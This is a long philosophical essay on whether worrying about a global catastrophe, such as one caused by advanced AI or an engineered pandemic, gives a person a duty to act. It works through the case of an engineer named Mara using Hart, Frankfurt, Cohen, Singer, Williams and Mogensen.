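# Whether Concern About a Catastrophic Risk Creates a Personal Duty to Act, and How Comparative Advantage Bears on It

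## The question and the kinds of responsibility involved

Many people believe that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an advanced AI system could kill a large part of humanity, and say they care about preventing it, but leave that work to others. Whether this is defensible is a moral question that draws on older philosophical disputes about how much people must do for strangers and what one person owes when many could help. The economic concept of comparative advantage is relevant because a task may be best done by whoever would give up the least other valuable work to do it.

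Take Mara, a software engineer. She puts the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 1 in 20 and worries about it. She has never worked on the problem or given money to anyone who does. When a friend asks why not, she says that "others are on it".

Mara is concerned in a fairly strict sense. She believes the outcome is a real possibility, and she cares whether it happens. Someone who quotes the same odds but feels nothing about them would not count as concerned.

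Her answer could mean several things. She may mean that the problem is under control, so nothing she did would change the outcome. She may mean that prevention is a job assigned to someone else. Or she may think that virologists and diplomats would do it better, and that she is more useful in her current work. Any one of these could be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. For instance, a government agency may have a legal duty to prevent pandemics but be doing it badly.

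The friend's question is unclear too. It could be any of these:

- Must Mara do something about the risk?
- Must she make it her work?
- If she does neither, may other people blame her?

People often confuse a duty to do something about a risk with a duty to make preventing it their work, and this causes a good deal of heated argument. The first duty might require Mara to donate yearly or spend a few evenings writing letters, while keeping her job. The second would reorder her life, so it needs a much stronger argument. An engineer who mistakes the first for the second may reject both.

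Blame is a separate matter. A person can fail in a duty and have a good excuse, such as unavoidable ignorance or coercion. A person can also owe something without being at fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* describes a customer who slips in a shop and breaks a vase. Most people think he should help to pay for it, and few would blame him. Philosophers also disagree about what blame is for. J. J. C. Smart held that people merit blame only so far as it encourages better conduct, while most others have thought blame should depend on what the person deserves. On Smart's view, whether to blame Mara depends partly on whether blame would move her to act or only make her stop talking about the subject. Even if she deserves blame, a colleague who does just as little seems badly placed to blame her.

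### What Mara is worried about

In this report, a catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or gravely harms a large part of humanity. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second definition follows *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013).

The two categories overlap only partly. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors recovered. A world regime that permanently blocked all further progress might kill hardly anyone, but Bostrom would still count it as existential, as a case of permanent stagnation.

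Other writers define these terms differently, which matters when comparing numbers. Congress wrote both terms into law in 2022, and the U.S. Code (*Title 6—Domestic Security*) limits existential risk to extinction. In the University of Queensland's (2026) report on experts' views of 24 kinds of AI risk, a "catastrophic" outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A million deaths is about one person in eight thousand, far short of a large part of humanity. Specialists haven't settled the definitions either. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the candidates because it is "not completely clear what this notion amounts to".

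Mara's 1 in 20 is unremarkable by current standards. The best recent comparison is a survey of a panel of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, ran in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive at the start of some five-year period would be dead by its end. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In the rapid case, the median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%. Mara's 5% also covers every cause, so it is well below the median expert's estimate for rapid progress.

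People who work on preventing the risk tend to give higher estimates. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* collected answers in February 2026 from 59 people attending a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. People who thought the risk negligible were unlikely to attend, so the figure is better evidence of what people in the field believe than of how large the risk is.

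Other estimates are lower. In October 2026, a Lancet commission on threats to health reported that the chance of human extinction this century is "non-zero". Anderson (2026) explains in *Is The World Ending?* that the commission relied on a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, put it at 0.4%. Those figures are four years old, and the field has changed a great deal since. They also cover only extinction, a much narrower event than the one Mara fears.

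There is no record of past cases on which to base any of these estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has put the chance of disaster at 10% to 20% and has also said that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". The example works even if Mara's number is wrong, as long as a sensible and fairly well-informed person could arrive at it.

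### What "responsible" can mean

Mara might naturally say next, "It's not my responsibility," which has at least four meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several of them with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. He survived, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. The word changes meaning several times in the story, and most readers follow without trouble, which is perhaps why the changes are easy to miss in an argument.

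*Causal responsibility* means being the cause of something, or a salient part of the cause. A faulty gasket can be responsible for a car's breaking down without being to blame for it. The captain means this kind of responsibility when he points to the storms.

*Backward-looking responsibility* is being open to blame or credit for what has happened. The captain is responsible for the drownings in this sense. This kind of responsibility usually requires that the person was capable of choosing, had some part in the outcome and did something wrong. That is why the captain's drinking matters and why a doctor's finding of insanity would have changed the verdict.

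*Role responsibility* is a duty that comes with a job, an office or an accepted position. The captain had it before the ship left harbour, and would have had it even if nothing had gone wrong. A parent has it for a child. Hart used "role" loosely enough to include temporary agreements, such as two friends climbing a mountain who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. He did not count every assigned task. A soldier whose officer tells him to pick up a piece of litter has a duty to obey, but Hart would not call that duty a responsibility. He guessed that "responsibility" fits duties that are fairly complex and need attention over a long time.

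The person with *forward-looking responsibility* is the one who ought to see to it that something happens or does not happen. Roles are the most common source of this responsibility, but perhaps not the only one. Suppose a hiker, alone in a dry forest, finds a campfire that somebody has left burning. She did not light it and is not a ranger, but most people would still say that she ought to see to it that the fire does not spread.

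A duty to "see to it" that something happens requires a result but leaves the means open. The hiker can call a ranger and wait instead of carrying the water herself. But if the responsibility is hers, she cannot assume that a ranger has probably noticed and walk on. Someone who hands a task to others normally keeps a duty to check that they are doing it. Mara has this duty only if she has a forward-looking responsibility of this kind, in which case it matters a great deal whether she has ever looked into who these others are.

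The four senses give different results for Mara. She has not caused the danger, unless her software contributes to it. No employer or agreement has put her in charge of preventing it. The catastrophe has not happened, so nobody can yet blame her for it, though they might blame her for doing nothing. These answers leave the forward-looking question open, and so does Boxer's amendment to Hart. Boxer argues that being a moral agent is itself a kind of role, which every normal adult holds for life, but she limits its responsibilities to the person's own actions and character. The dispute is over whether responsibility for her own actions requires Mara to look after other people's safety.

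The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) explains that philosophers also ascribe forward-looking responsibility to groups, and that what a group's duty requires of each member is a separate problem.

### Duty, and what lies beyond it

A duty is something a person is wrong not to do, unless they cannot do it or have a weightier moral reason not to. Some duties are exact. If Mara has promised to repay a friend $200 on Friday, the sum, the day and the creditor are all fixed.

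An *imperfect duty* leaves its holder some latitude over when, how and how much to act. The standard example since Kant is beneficence, the duty to help others. A man who walks past a charity collector one morning has done nothing wrong. If he walks past every collector for forty years and never helps anybody in any other way, he has failed in the duty, though no one could say on which day he failed. The word "imperfect" is therefore misleading, because the duty is real and its holder can breach it, even though it doesn't require him to act on any particular occasion.

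An act is *supererogatory* if it is good to do but not required. The usual modern example is giving a kidney to a stranger. People admire the donor but don't reproach those who keep both kidneys. An imperfect duty also allows a person to decline on a given day, but not for her whole life, whereas she can go her whole life without giving a kidney and do no wrong.

These distinctions help clarify where Mara and her friend might disagree. Mara could say that she has a duty to help others but already fulfils it elsewhere, for example by giving a tenth of her salary to malaria prevention. (The example leaves open whether she does, and this defence depends on it.) She could add that changing her career to work on prevention would be like giving the kidney. Her friend might answer that latitude has limits, and that someone who sees a danger to billions of people cannot treat it as one good cause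 among many. The friend might also grant the point about careers and still insist on a donation. If the career change is supererogatory, no one may blame Mara for not making it, but that doesn't settle whether she must do something smaller.

### Why the question became pressing

Most people who fear a global catastrophe never have to defend what they do about it, but people in two overlapping communities, effective altruism and the rationalist community, often do. Effective altruism is a movement and a field of research that took shape in Oxford around 2010. Its members try to work out from evidence and argument how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then do it. The rationalist community grew up in the same years around blogs, above all LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded in 2009. Its members try to reason better by attaching probabilities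 to their beliefs and noticing when their actions don't match them. Many of them were worrying about advanced AI well before the subject was respectable.

Someone in these circles probably has an estimate of the risk, as Mara does, and knows people who will ask what she is doing about it. She will also have heard the argument that the stakes are enormous. *The case for reducing existential risks*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation within effective altruism, multiplies a 3% chance of extinction by a population of 10 billion to get 300 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. It recommends reducing such risks as the top area for anyone who wants a career with a large positive impact.

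Bostrom also counts future generations. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> more people could live lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10<sup>-8</sup>) would then be worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation. By this calculation, an engineer who reduced the risk by an amount too small to measure would do more expected good than most doctors do in a lifetime.

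The calculation assumes, as Bostrom acknowledges, that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. Many philosophers reject one or the other assumption. He also presents the priority on avoiding existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and he allows that there are other moral ends. Someone who accepts the calculation has learned where her efforts would do the most good, but she would need a further argument to conclude that she must direct them there. Effective altruists disagree about whether doing the most good is a duty or an opportunity.

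## Whether concern itself creates a duty

Mara's friend has a quick argument that she must do something:

1. Mara cares whether the catastrophe happens.
2. To care about something is to be disposed to act on it.
3. Whoever cares and does not act is insincere or inconsistent.
4. So Mara has a duty to act.

This argument is common, though people rarely spell it out, and it has more than one flaw. A reader commenting on the online essay *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* wrote that someone who genuinely believes something and doesn't follow through on it is "somewhat morally culpable". The argument is attractive because it seems to need no theory of what people owe to strangers. Mara has already admitted that she cares, and the friend only wants her to act on that concern.

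### What caring involves

In one of the best-known accounts of caring, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes it as a commitment to a desire. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, distinguishes caring from wanting with the example of a man who idly wants to flick away a crumb. The man wouldn't mind if the desire vanished, so he doesn't care about flicking the crumb. Someone who cares about a thing also wants to go on wanting it. She feels it as a lapse if she neglects the desire, and she is disposed to revive it if it starts to fade.

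On this account the friend is right that caring and acting are connected. But someone disposed to act will do so only when she sees something useful to do and nothing she cares about more stands in the way. A mother whose son is having an operation sits in the waiting room because nothing she could do would help. So Mara's inaction is weak evidence about how much she cares until her friend knows what she thinks she could do. If she wouldn't spend ten minutes on a letter she believed would halve the risk, though, few people would believe she cared.

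The argument also conflates two kinds of concern. Mara's is ordinary worry, which can come and go with the news, and she may be relieved when it goes. Frankfurt's kind of caring is more demanding. People who care in his sense are plausibly disposed to act, but it is much less plausible that everyone who worries is, and the friend has established only that Mara worries.

### Believing one thing and doing another

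The political philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a similar challenge in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're so Rich* (2000), where he asked how well-off people who believe in economic equality, himself included, can justify keeping their money. In a version of the argument in his Gifford Lectures, *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, he recalled hearing Harold Lever, a millionaire Labour politician, on a phone-in programme in the 1970s. The Labour Party was close to insolvency, and a caller asked Lever why he didn't pay off its debt himself, since he would still have plenty left. Lever did not answer, and the host treated the question as impertinent. Cohen thought it was a good question, whatever the right answer was.

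Cohen did not conclude that rich egalitarians are lying about what they believe. Philosophers have argued since Socrates about whether anyone can intentionally do what he thinks wrong. In the early 1960s Alan Montefiore, an Oxford philosopher, asked many people. About half said it was possible, half said it wasn't, and both groups thought their answer was obvious. R. M. Hare agreed with Socrates that it was impossible. He wondered what could show that a man really believes he ought to do something if he can do it but has no intention of doing it. Cohen replied that other behaviour can show it, such as sincerely regretting his failure to act, or criticising other people even when doing so harms him. By that standard Mara may well be sincere. She might, for instance, have fallen out with her brother over his jokes about the end of the world.

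The remaining charge is inconsistency. Cohen was puzzled by people who believed in equality, kept their money, and also thought that their behaviour was in line with their principles. A rich man who says "I ought to give more, but I'm no worse than most people" is instead offering an excuse, because he accepts that giving was the right thing to do and asks only for less blame. Someone who offers a justification denies that he ought to have given the money. Mara offers a justification when she says that "others are on it". If she said instead that she ought to help but was too lazy, she would be admitting a failing, and her friend would have no inconsistency to expose.

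Whether Mara's justification is consistent with her beliefs depends on what she believes. Cohen pointed out that he might think London would look better with more neo-Gothic buildings without thinking he had to join a society to promote them. Only people who hold that everyone must always bring about the most good can infer "I must do it" directly from "this would be good", and most philosophers don't hold that view. Egalitarians have more trouble justifying themselves if they think inequality is unjust and keep money they have only because of that injustice. Mara believes that a catastrophe would be terrible. She would be inconsistent if she also believed that everyone in her position ought to help prevent it, but made an exception for herself.

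The friend may object that billions of lives matter more than architecture. That is a fair point, but any duty would then come from the size of the stakes, which are the same for people who don't care.

Suppose that Mara is inconsistent. She could resolve the inconsistency by acting, but also by ceasing to care, which might take a year or so of not reading the news. That would hardly satisfy her friend, so he must think she has a reason to act that doesn't depend on her concern, and the argument doesn't include one. Frankfurt counts love as a form of caring, and thinks that a person who loves someone thereby has a reason to help them. Yet he says that loving "entails no special obligation to the beloved", who may not even know they are loved. If love creates no obligation, it is hard to see how worrying about humanity could.

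### The indifferent colleague

Mara shares an office with Owen. He has read the same reports and also puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 20. He has the same skills, salary and free time, and differs from her only in that he doesn't care about the risk.

If concern created the duty, Mara would have to act, and Owen would be free to spend his weekends as he liked because he doesn't mind whether billions of people die. This seems backwards, since most people would think worse of Owen than of Mara. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people blame others for their attitudes and characters as well as for what they do, so Owen's indifference may be a fault in addition to his inaction.

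A person can also care a great deal without having a duty. Imagine a man who believes an astrologer's prediction that a comet will strike in March, and who thinks about nothing else. He cares far more than Mara does, but he has no duty to prevent the collision. Caring can make such a mistake harder to correct. *The Moral, the Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About* (2002) argues against Frankfurt that caring about something can blind a person to what is really important to him.

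Some philosophers would dispute the verdict on Owen. David Hume held that reason alone cannot move anyone to act morally, and that morality depends on feelings such as sympathy. The standard objection, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a Humean may be unable to explain why moral reasoning is valid for people who feel no concern for others. A Humean could accept this and say that Owen has no reason to act and so no duty. Followers of Kant say that reason requires Owen to consider other people whatever he feels.

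Even on a view close to Hume's, Owen probably has a reason to want a global catastrophe prevented, though not yet a moral duty. Frankfurt thinks that things are important to a person only because of what that person cares about. But he adds that vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about their health. Owen presumably cares about staying alive, and perhaps about a daughter or a football club. A global catastrophe could put an end to all of these, so preventing it is important to him even if he never thinks about it.

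An indifferent person could escape the duty entirely only if he were like the man in Hume's example, who prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. Frankfurt grants that this man makes no logical mistake, but says that people would rightly call him crazy. Perhaps he has an excuse, as an insane person might, but ordinary indifference is very different from his.

### What Mara's concern does change

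Mara's concern still makes some difference to her position. For one thing, she can't plead ignorance, because people who worry about a danger have usually found out something about it. But her knowledge removes that excuse, and Owen has the same knowledge. Deliberately avoiding it would not have excused him either. Aristotle counted drunkenness among the conditions that can excuse, but a person may still be to blame for getting drunk. Someone who suspects a danger and deliberately avoids looking into it is in much the same position.

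Concern may also mean that she is well placed to act. A person who cares about the outcome is more likely to persist with dull work, and may already know which organisations are short of engineers. On most views, who should help depends partly on who is able to. But these advantages matter because they make her useful, and they would matter just as much if they had nothing to do with her concern.

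Mara's concern can also expose her to a charge of hypocrisy. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes two traditions of thought about hypocrisy. In one, hypocrites advocate principles they aren't committed to, in order to mislead or manipulate others. In the other, they seek exceptions for themselves. Mara worries quietly, so she does neither. She would become a hypocrite if she talked gravely about extinction at dinner parties to impress the other guests, or if she scolded Owen for his inaction while excusing her own.

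If Mara did scold Owen, he could fairly tell her that she was in no position to. Many philosophers accept what *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* calls the "Nonhypocrisy Condition", which says that a person has the standing to blame someone for breaking a norm only if the blame is not hypocritical. Piovarchy explains the fault as a kind of dishonesty. People who blame others signal their own commitment to the norm, and the hypocrite's signal is false. But Mara can avoid this charge by staying silent, which does nothing about the risk. Her hypocrisy also would not make her wrong about the danger or excuse Owen.

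Her concern could lead to a duty if she made a promise. Suppose she tells a small charity she will write the software for its outbreak-warning system by June, and the charity turns away another volunteer. She now owes the charity that software by that date. Her worry explains why she made the promise, but the duty comes from the promise and the charity's reliance on it. Owen would owe just as much if he had made the same promise to impress a girlfriend. A job can bind a person in a similar way, and some writers think people can take responsibility for an outcome simply by choosing to.

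### The Copenhagen interpretation of ethics

Treating concern as the source of duty also has a bad practical effect, which the blogger Jai Dhyani described in *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (2015). The title refers to an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which observing a particle changes its state. People who apply the ethical version blame whoever notices or gets involved in a problem, at the very least for not doing more, even if that person has made it slightly better. Dhyani doesn't hold this view but thinks it is popular.

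One of Dhyani's examples is from New York, where in 2010 the city randomly chose which applicants to admit to a programme for the homeless and tracked the rest for comparison. By his account, the programme was already helping as many people as it could, and the only change was that those it turned away were now labelled a control group. The Manhattan borough president demanded an immediate end to the experiment and accused the city of making guinea pigs of vulnerable people. Another example is from Detroit, where thousands of poor households faced losing their water over unpaid bills. PETA, an animal-rights group, offered to pay the bill of any family that went vegan for 30 days. Critics denounced PETA, although almost everyone else had offered these families nothing.

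The examples are not equally strong. Some readers replied that people may object to an offer because it corrupts something they value, or because those who profit from a problem gain a reason to prolong it. Someone could dislike PETA's use of a family's need for water to promote its cause without believing that noticing a problem makes anyone guilty of it. The New York case is harder to explain in these ways, if Dhyani is right that the experiment left nobody worse off.

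The habit gives people a reason to look away. Once Mara mentions her 1 in 20 over lunch, her friend asks what she is doing about it, and nobody asks Owen. If she gives $100, someone can ask why she didn't give $1,000. It is easiest for her to drop the subject and not read the next report. Dhyani suspected that this is why people are so uncomfortable talking about suffering they could relieve. Rathi (2026), in *Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*, quotes a later account by Elias Kunnas, who says the trap works "wherever action creates liability but inaction doesn't". The trap is especially damaging with catastrophic risks, because nobody can start to prevent a disaster until someone pays attention to it.

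Holding Owen to the same standard as Mara solves this problem. If both must do a certain amount whatever they feel, neither gains anything by not caring or not looking into the risk. That amount depends on the duty of beneficence, which applies whether or not people feel concerned.

### Having contributed to the risk

Contributing to a risk is a much firmer source of duty. Suppose the hiker who found a campfire burning in a dry forest had instead lit it herself. Hardly anyone would doubt that she must keep the fire from spreading, even if she didn't care about forests. Most people think the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to help them. It is also more specific. Someone who has helped create a danger ought to stop adding to it, warn the people it threatens and do what she can to put it right.

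People contribute to a risk to different degrees. If Mara had written faulty software for a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses, she would have a duty to deal with the fault, and Owen would not. If her only connection with the danger is that she pays taxes to a government with nuclear weapons, she shares that connection with millions of people and is much less responsible. She might also profit from a risk without adding to it, for example by owning shares in a company that does. Cohen thought that people who benefit from what they themselves call an injustice need an excuse or justification for keeping the benefit, if they could give it up in a way that helps the victims. It seems reasonable to ask Mara for a similar justification for keeping her dividends, though profiting from a risk is not the same as causing it.

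People who work at the leading AI companies are the most disputed case. In June 2025 Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, published *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* on LessWrong. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller answered with *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working...*. He wrote that people who fear extinction from AI must be willing to call those who build it evil and ostracise them, or they "look like hypocrites". This repeats the friend's argument, with blaming in place of helping, and it has the same flaw, because a person can be convinced of the danger and still think that public shaming would be unjust or would backfire.

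Several people replied to Miller along those lines. One distinguished doing evil from being evil, and cited a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of some local hooligans. His wife tells him he should pray for an end to the sins, not the sinners. Others have been as harsh as Miller. *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a farewell post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who work for AI companies of "complicity in bringing about potentially world-ending technology".

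Many of the accused don't think they are making things worse. One participant in the dispute said he worked on alignment at OpenAI because he took the risk seriously. A few months later, Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, wrote that he was joining Anthropic to help design its model's character because he thought this might be the best way for him to help. Another participant worked at Anthropic on making its models more capable. He believed this reduced existential risk on balance, though he put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at about 25%. He argued that taking such a job usually breaks no moral rule if the person doesn't expect it to do the harm that critics foresee. An opponent answered that people are still responsible for consequences they didn't know about, just as someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud still owes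 something to its customers.

Both had a point, because they were partly talking about different things. Sincere error can reduce blame, but how much depends on how the person came to be wrong. One commenter mentioned Thomas Midgley, who insisted that his leaded petrol was safe even when others showed him evidence that it wasn't. His sincerity is a poor excuse. Employees of AI companies can't say that nobody warned them either, since several of their own chief executives have publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction. Some have no doubt weighed the arguments carefully and disagreed, and if they are wrong they deserve much less blame than those who never considered them. The participant from Anthropic himself accepted that negligence or wilful ignorance could be a fair charge against many people in the industry.

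People who cause harm through a sincere mistake still have a duty to put things right, just as a customer who slips and breaks a vase does. That duty begins before the mistake is discovered. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that her work is immensely harmful already has reason to keep checking whether it is, and to decide in advance what would make her leave. Employees can help repay customers after a swindle, but nobody would be left to repay after human extinction, so people who may be contributing to it have to do their checking beforehand.

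## How much the duty to help can demand

As far as Mara knows, she has not added to the danger. If she must help to prevent a catastrophe, it is because people have a general duty to help others. The best-known argument that this duty is a heavy one is Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees. It runs roughly as follows:

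1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. A person who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering by giving to relief funds, and most of what they would give up is much less important.
4. So they ought to give.

Singer supported the second premise with a story. A man passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He can wade in and save the child, though his clothes will get muddy, and almost everyone thinks he must. Singer held that the duty is the same if the child is thousands of miles away, or if many other people could help just as easily. Most people regard giving to famine relief as generous but optional. If Singer is right, it is a duty, and someone who buys new clothes instead is acting wrongly, like a man who walks past the pond.

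Singer also offered a weaker version of the premise, in which a person must prevent something very bad only if she can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. This allows many more exceptions. Pomona College's teaching notes on the essay use the example of a promise to meet someone. Keeping a promise is morally significant, so the weak version, read literally, would not require anyone to break a promise to meet for lunch in order to save the child. Singer preferred the strong version but thought even the weak one would greatly change how people in rich countries live.

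### From the pond to a catastrophe

Most of the argument still works with a global catastrophe in place of the famine, since nobody disputes that the catastrophe would be very bad. But unlike Mara, the man at the pond can see the person he would help, is almost certain to succeed, and can go home afterwards.

The lack of a visible victim probably matters least. Suppose someone notices that the fence around a school pond has fallen down and could put it back up in ten minutes. No child is drowning, and perhaps none ever will, but most people would say that they should mend the fence.

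Mending the fence removes most of the danger, but nothing Mara could do would remove most of the danger of a global catastrophe. Singer's premise is about preventing bad things, so it must be extended to cover small reductions in their probability. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If smaller gifts have proportional effects, $10,000 from Mara would reduce the risk by one in ten billion.

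The enormous stakes compensate for this, at least for those willing to act on such small probabilities. If the catastrophe killed everyone, Mara's gift would save about 0.8 of a life in expectation among the eight billion people now alive. Charity evaluators usually estimate that malaria nets save a life for around $5,000, so the same money spent on nets would save about two. On this cautious figure, malaria nets do more for people alive today. The case for spending the money on preventing extinction depends on counting future generations as well, or on assuming that the money would reduce the risk by more.

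Reducing the risk of extinction also has no natural end. The man at the pond has finished once the child is on the bank. Relieving poverty takes far longer, but each gift does less good as the worst-off become better off. Each percentage point cut from the risk of extinction is worth the same, so if Mara and a few thousand others cut it from 5% to 4%, cutting it to 3% would do just as much good.

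On the strong version of Singer's premise, Mara would have to change her career if she could help substantially with prevention. She would also have to keep giving until giving more would "cause as much suffering" to herself or her dependents as it relieved (Singer, quoted in Noggle 2009, *Give Till It Hurts?*). On the weak version, she could keep a career she valued, because losing it would be a significant sacrifice. She would owe what she could easily spare, such as the money she spends on gadgets and some of her free evenings.

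### The demandingness objection

Many philosophers think the strong version must be false because it requires so much. This *demandingness objection* is usually made against utilitarianism, the theory that people ought always to do whatever produces the most well-being overall. If the theory implies that Mara may keep nothing that would do more good elsewhere, the objectors say, we should reject the theory rather than fault how she lives.

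A person can have a duty even when fulfilling it requires a great sacrifice. Many planters in 1800 would have been ruined if they had freed the people they enslaved, but they still ought to have freed them. The planters were wronging those people, however, while Mara is only failing to help, and a limit is more plausible for a duty to help than for a duty to stop wronging someone. Anyone who thinks the duty to help has a limit has to explain why it does and where that limit lies.

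In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams argued that utilitarianism attacks a person's *integrity*, by which he meant the connection between her actions and the convictions that make her who she is. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who strongly opposes chemical and biological weapons but hears of a job in a laboratory that works on them. If George declines, a more zealous chemist will take the job and get the work done faster, so a utilitarian must say that George should accept. Williams traced this verdict to *negative responsibility*, the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Someone who accepts that idea must be ready to drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's behaviour makes it useful to do so. Venkatesh defends utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature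 of Persons*, but counts Williams's objection among the influential ones that have led so many philosophers to reject it.

How far Williams's argument protects Mara depends on her job. If she has spent eleven years on software that helps deaf children learn to speak, and thinks of it as the point of her working life, Williams would say that she need not treat it as one more item in a calculation. Leaving would hardly threaten her integrity if she maintains an online casino's payment system and finds it dull, though she might then have trouble paying her mortgage. Williams did not say how much people must do for others instead, so his argument does not establish any specific duty for her.

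Stefan Riedener argues in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that caring as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He still thinks people should plausibly do much more for the far future than they do now.

Samuel Scheffler proposed a more exact limit, a *prerogative* for each person to give her own interests and projects more weight than they would have from an impartial point of view. If Mara may count her own good 100 times as heavily as a stranger's, she may refuse any sacrifice that would benefit others less than 100 times as much as it would harm her. She would still have to help when others would gain a lot and she would lose little. Whether she must give up a career or only a few hundred dollars therefore depends on the multiplier, which Scheffler did not specify.

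An older way to limit the duty is to treat it as imperfect, which Noggle offers as a moderate answer to Singer. Mara could then plausibly fulfill the duty by giving a tenth of her salary to malaria prevention, and she would have no special duty to address the risk of a global catastrophe.

This latitude doesn't always apply. The man at the pond can't excuse himself by saying that he has already given to charity this year, because the child will die unless he acts now. Mara is usually more like a man passing a charity collector, since the need is vast, many others could help, and little depends on what she does today. She would be more like the man at the pond if she discovered that only she could repair a dangerous fault in a laboratory's software, or that she could halve the risk by writing one letter.

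### How the far future changes the objection

Philosophers worked out these limits with poverty in mind. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Andreas Mogensen argues that philosophers have largely misunderstood what utilitarianism requires. So many people may live in the future that a utilitarian should apparently prioritize improving their prospects over relieving present poverty. Mogensen thinks this calls for four revisions to the debate about how much morality can demand.

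One concerns Scheffler's prerogative. In its simplest form, Mara must do something only if it maximises

her own welfare + (everyone else's welfare ÷ *k*),

where *k* is her multiplier. With Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> possible future people, taking a millionth of one percentage point off the risk of extinction is worth 100 million lives. Mara would therefore have to give up her life for a very slightly larger reduction unless *k* was more than 100 million. But with *k* at 100 million she could refuse to run even a 1 in 100 million risk of death to save a child for certain. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures for road deaths, that is the risk of driving five miles. If humanity might also settle other star systems, *k* would have to exceed 10<sup>20</sup>. She could then decline a risk far smaller than that of a trip to the supermarket, even to save billions of people.

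A fixed cap on sacrifice, say a fifth of a person's lifetime income, would avoid these results, but it would also allow someone who had reached the cap to let a million people die rather than spend another $50.

Another revision concerns the state of the world. Elizabeth Ashford answered Williams by saying that morality is so demanding because the world is in a constant state of emergency, in which rich people can always save someone in desperate need. In better times, she thought, a utilitarian could live with integrity. Mogensen replies with a model of economic growth that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928. Everyone in a generation is equally well off, so nobody needs rescuing. Each generation consumes part of its wealth and leaves the rest to earn a return, *r*, for its successors. In each period there is also a small chance, *δ*, that humanity dies out. A generation that counts later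 people's welfare equally should save a share of its output of approximately

(*r* − *δ*) ÷ *ηr*,

where *η* measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With *r* at 4%, *δ* at 0.1% and *η* at 1, it should save 97.5%. The model is very crude, but a more realistic one by James Mirrlees still gave savings of up to 50% of income.

Economists have tried to bring the figure down in two ways, and Mogensen thinks neither works. Some give less weight to people's welfare the later they live. Even at a discount rate of 1% a year, cutting one living person's risk of death by one in a million would then matter about as much as preventing 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> deaths 5,000 years from now. Others raise *η*, which gives less weight to later generations because they will probably be richer. But raising it to 2 would require someone who spends $36,000 a year to give up as much as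 half of that to keep someone who lives on $360 a year from losing 1%.

Ashford's explanation still applies to Mara, since a 1 in 20 chance of a global catastrophe is surely an emergency. Mogensen's model suggests that a utilitarian's duties would remain demanding after the emergency ended.

He also reconsiders the view, whose best-known defender is Liam Murphy, that each person owes only what she would owe if everyone did their part. This makes the duty to relieve poverty light, because many modest gifts would be enough. But it may make the duty to protect the far future heavier. If later generations do their part by being careful, humanity will probably last longer than if they are reckless, so reducing risk now is worth more. If Mara's contemporaries all did their part, however, there would be much less left for her to do.

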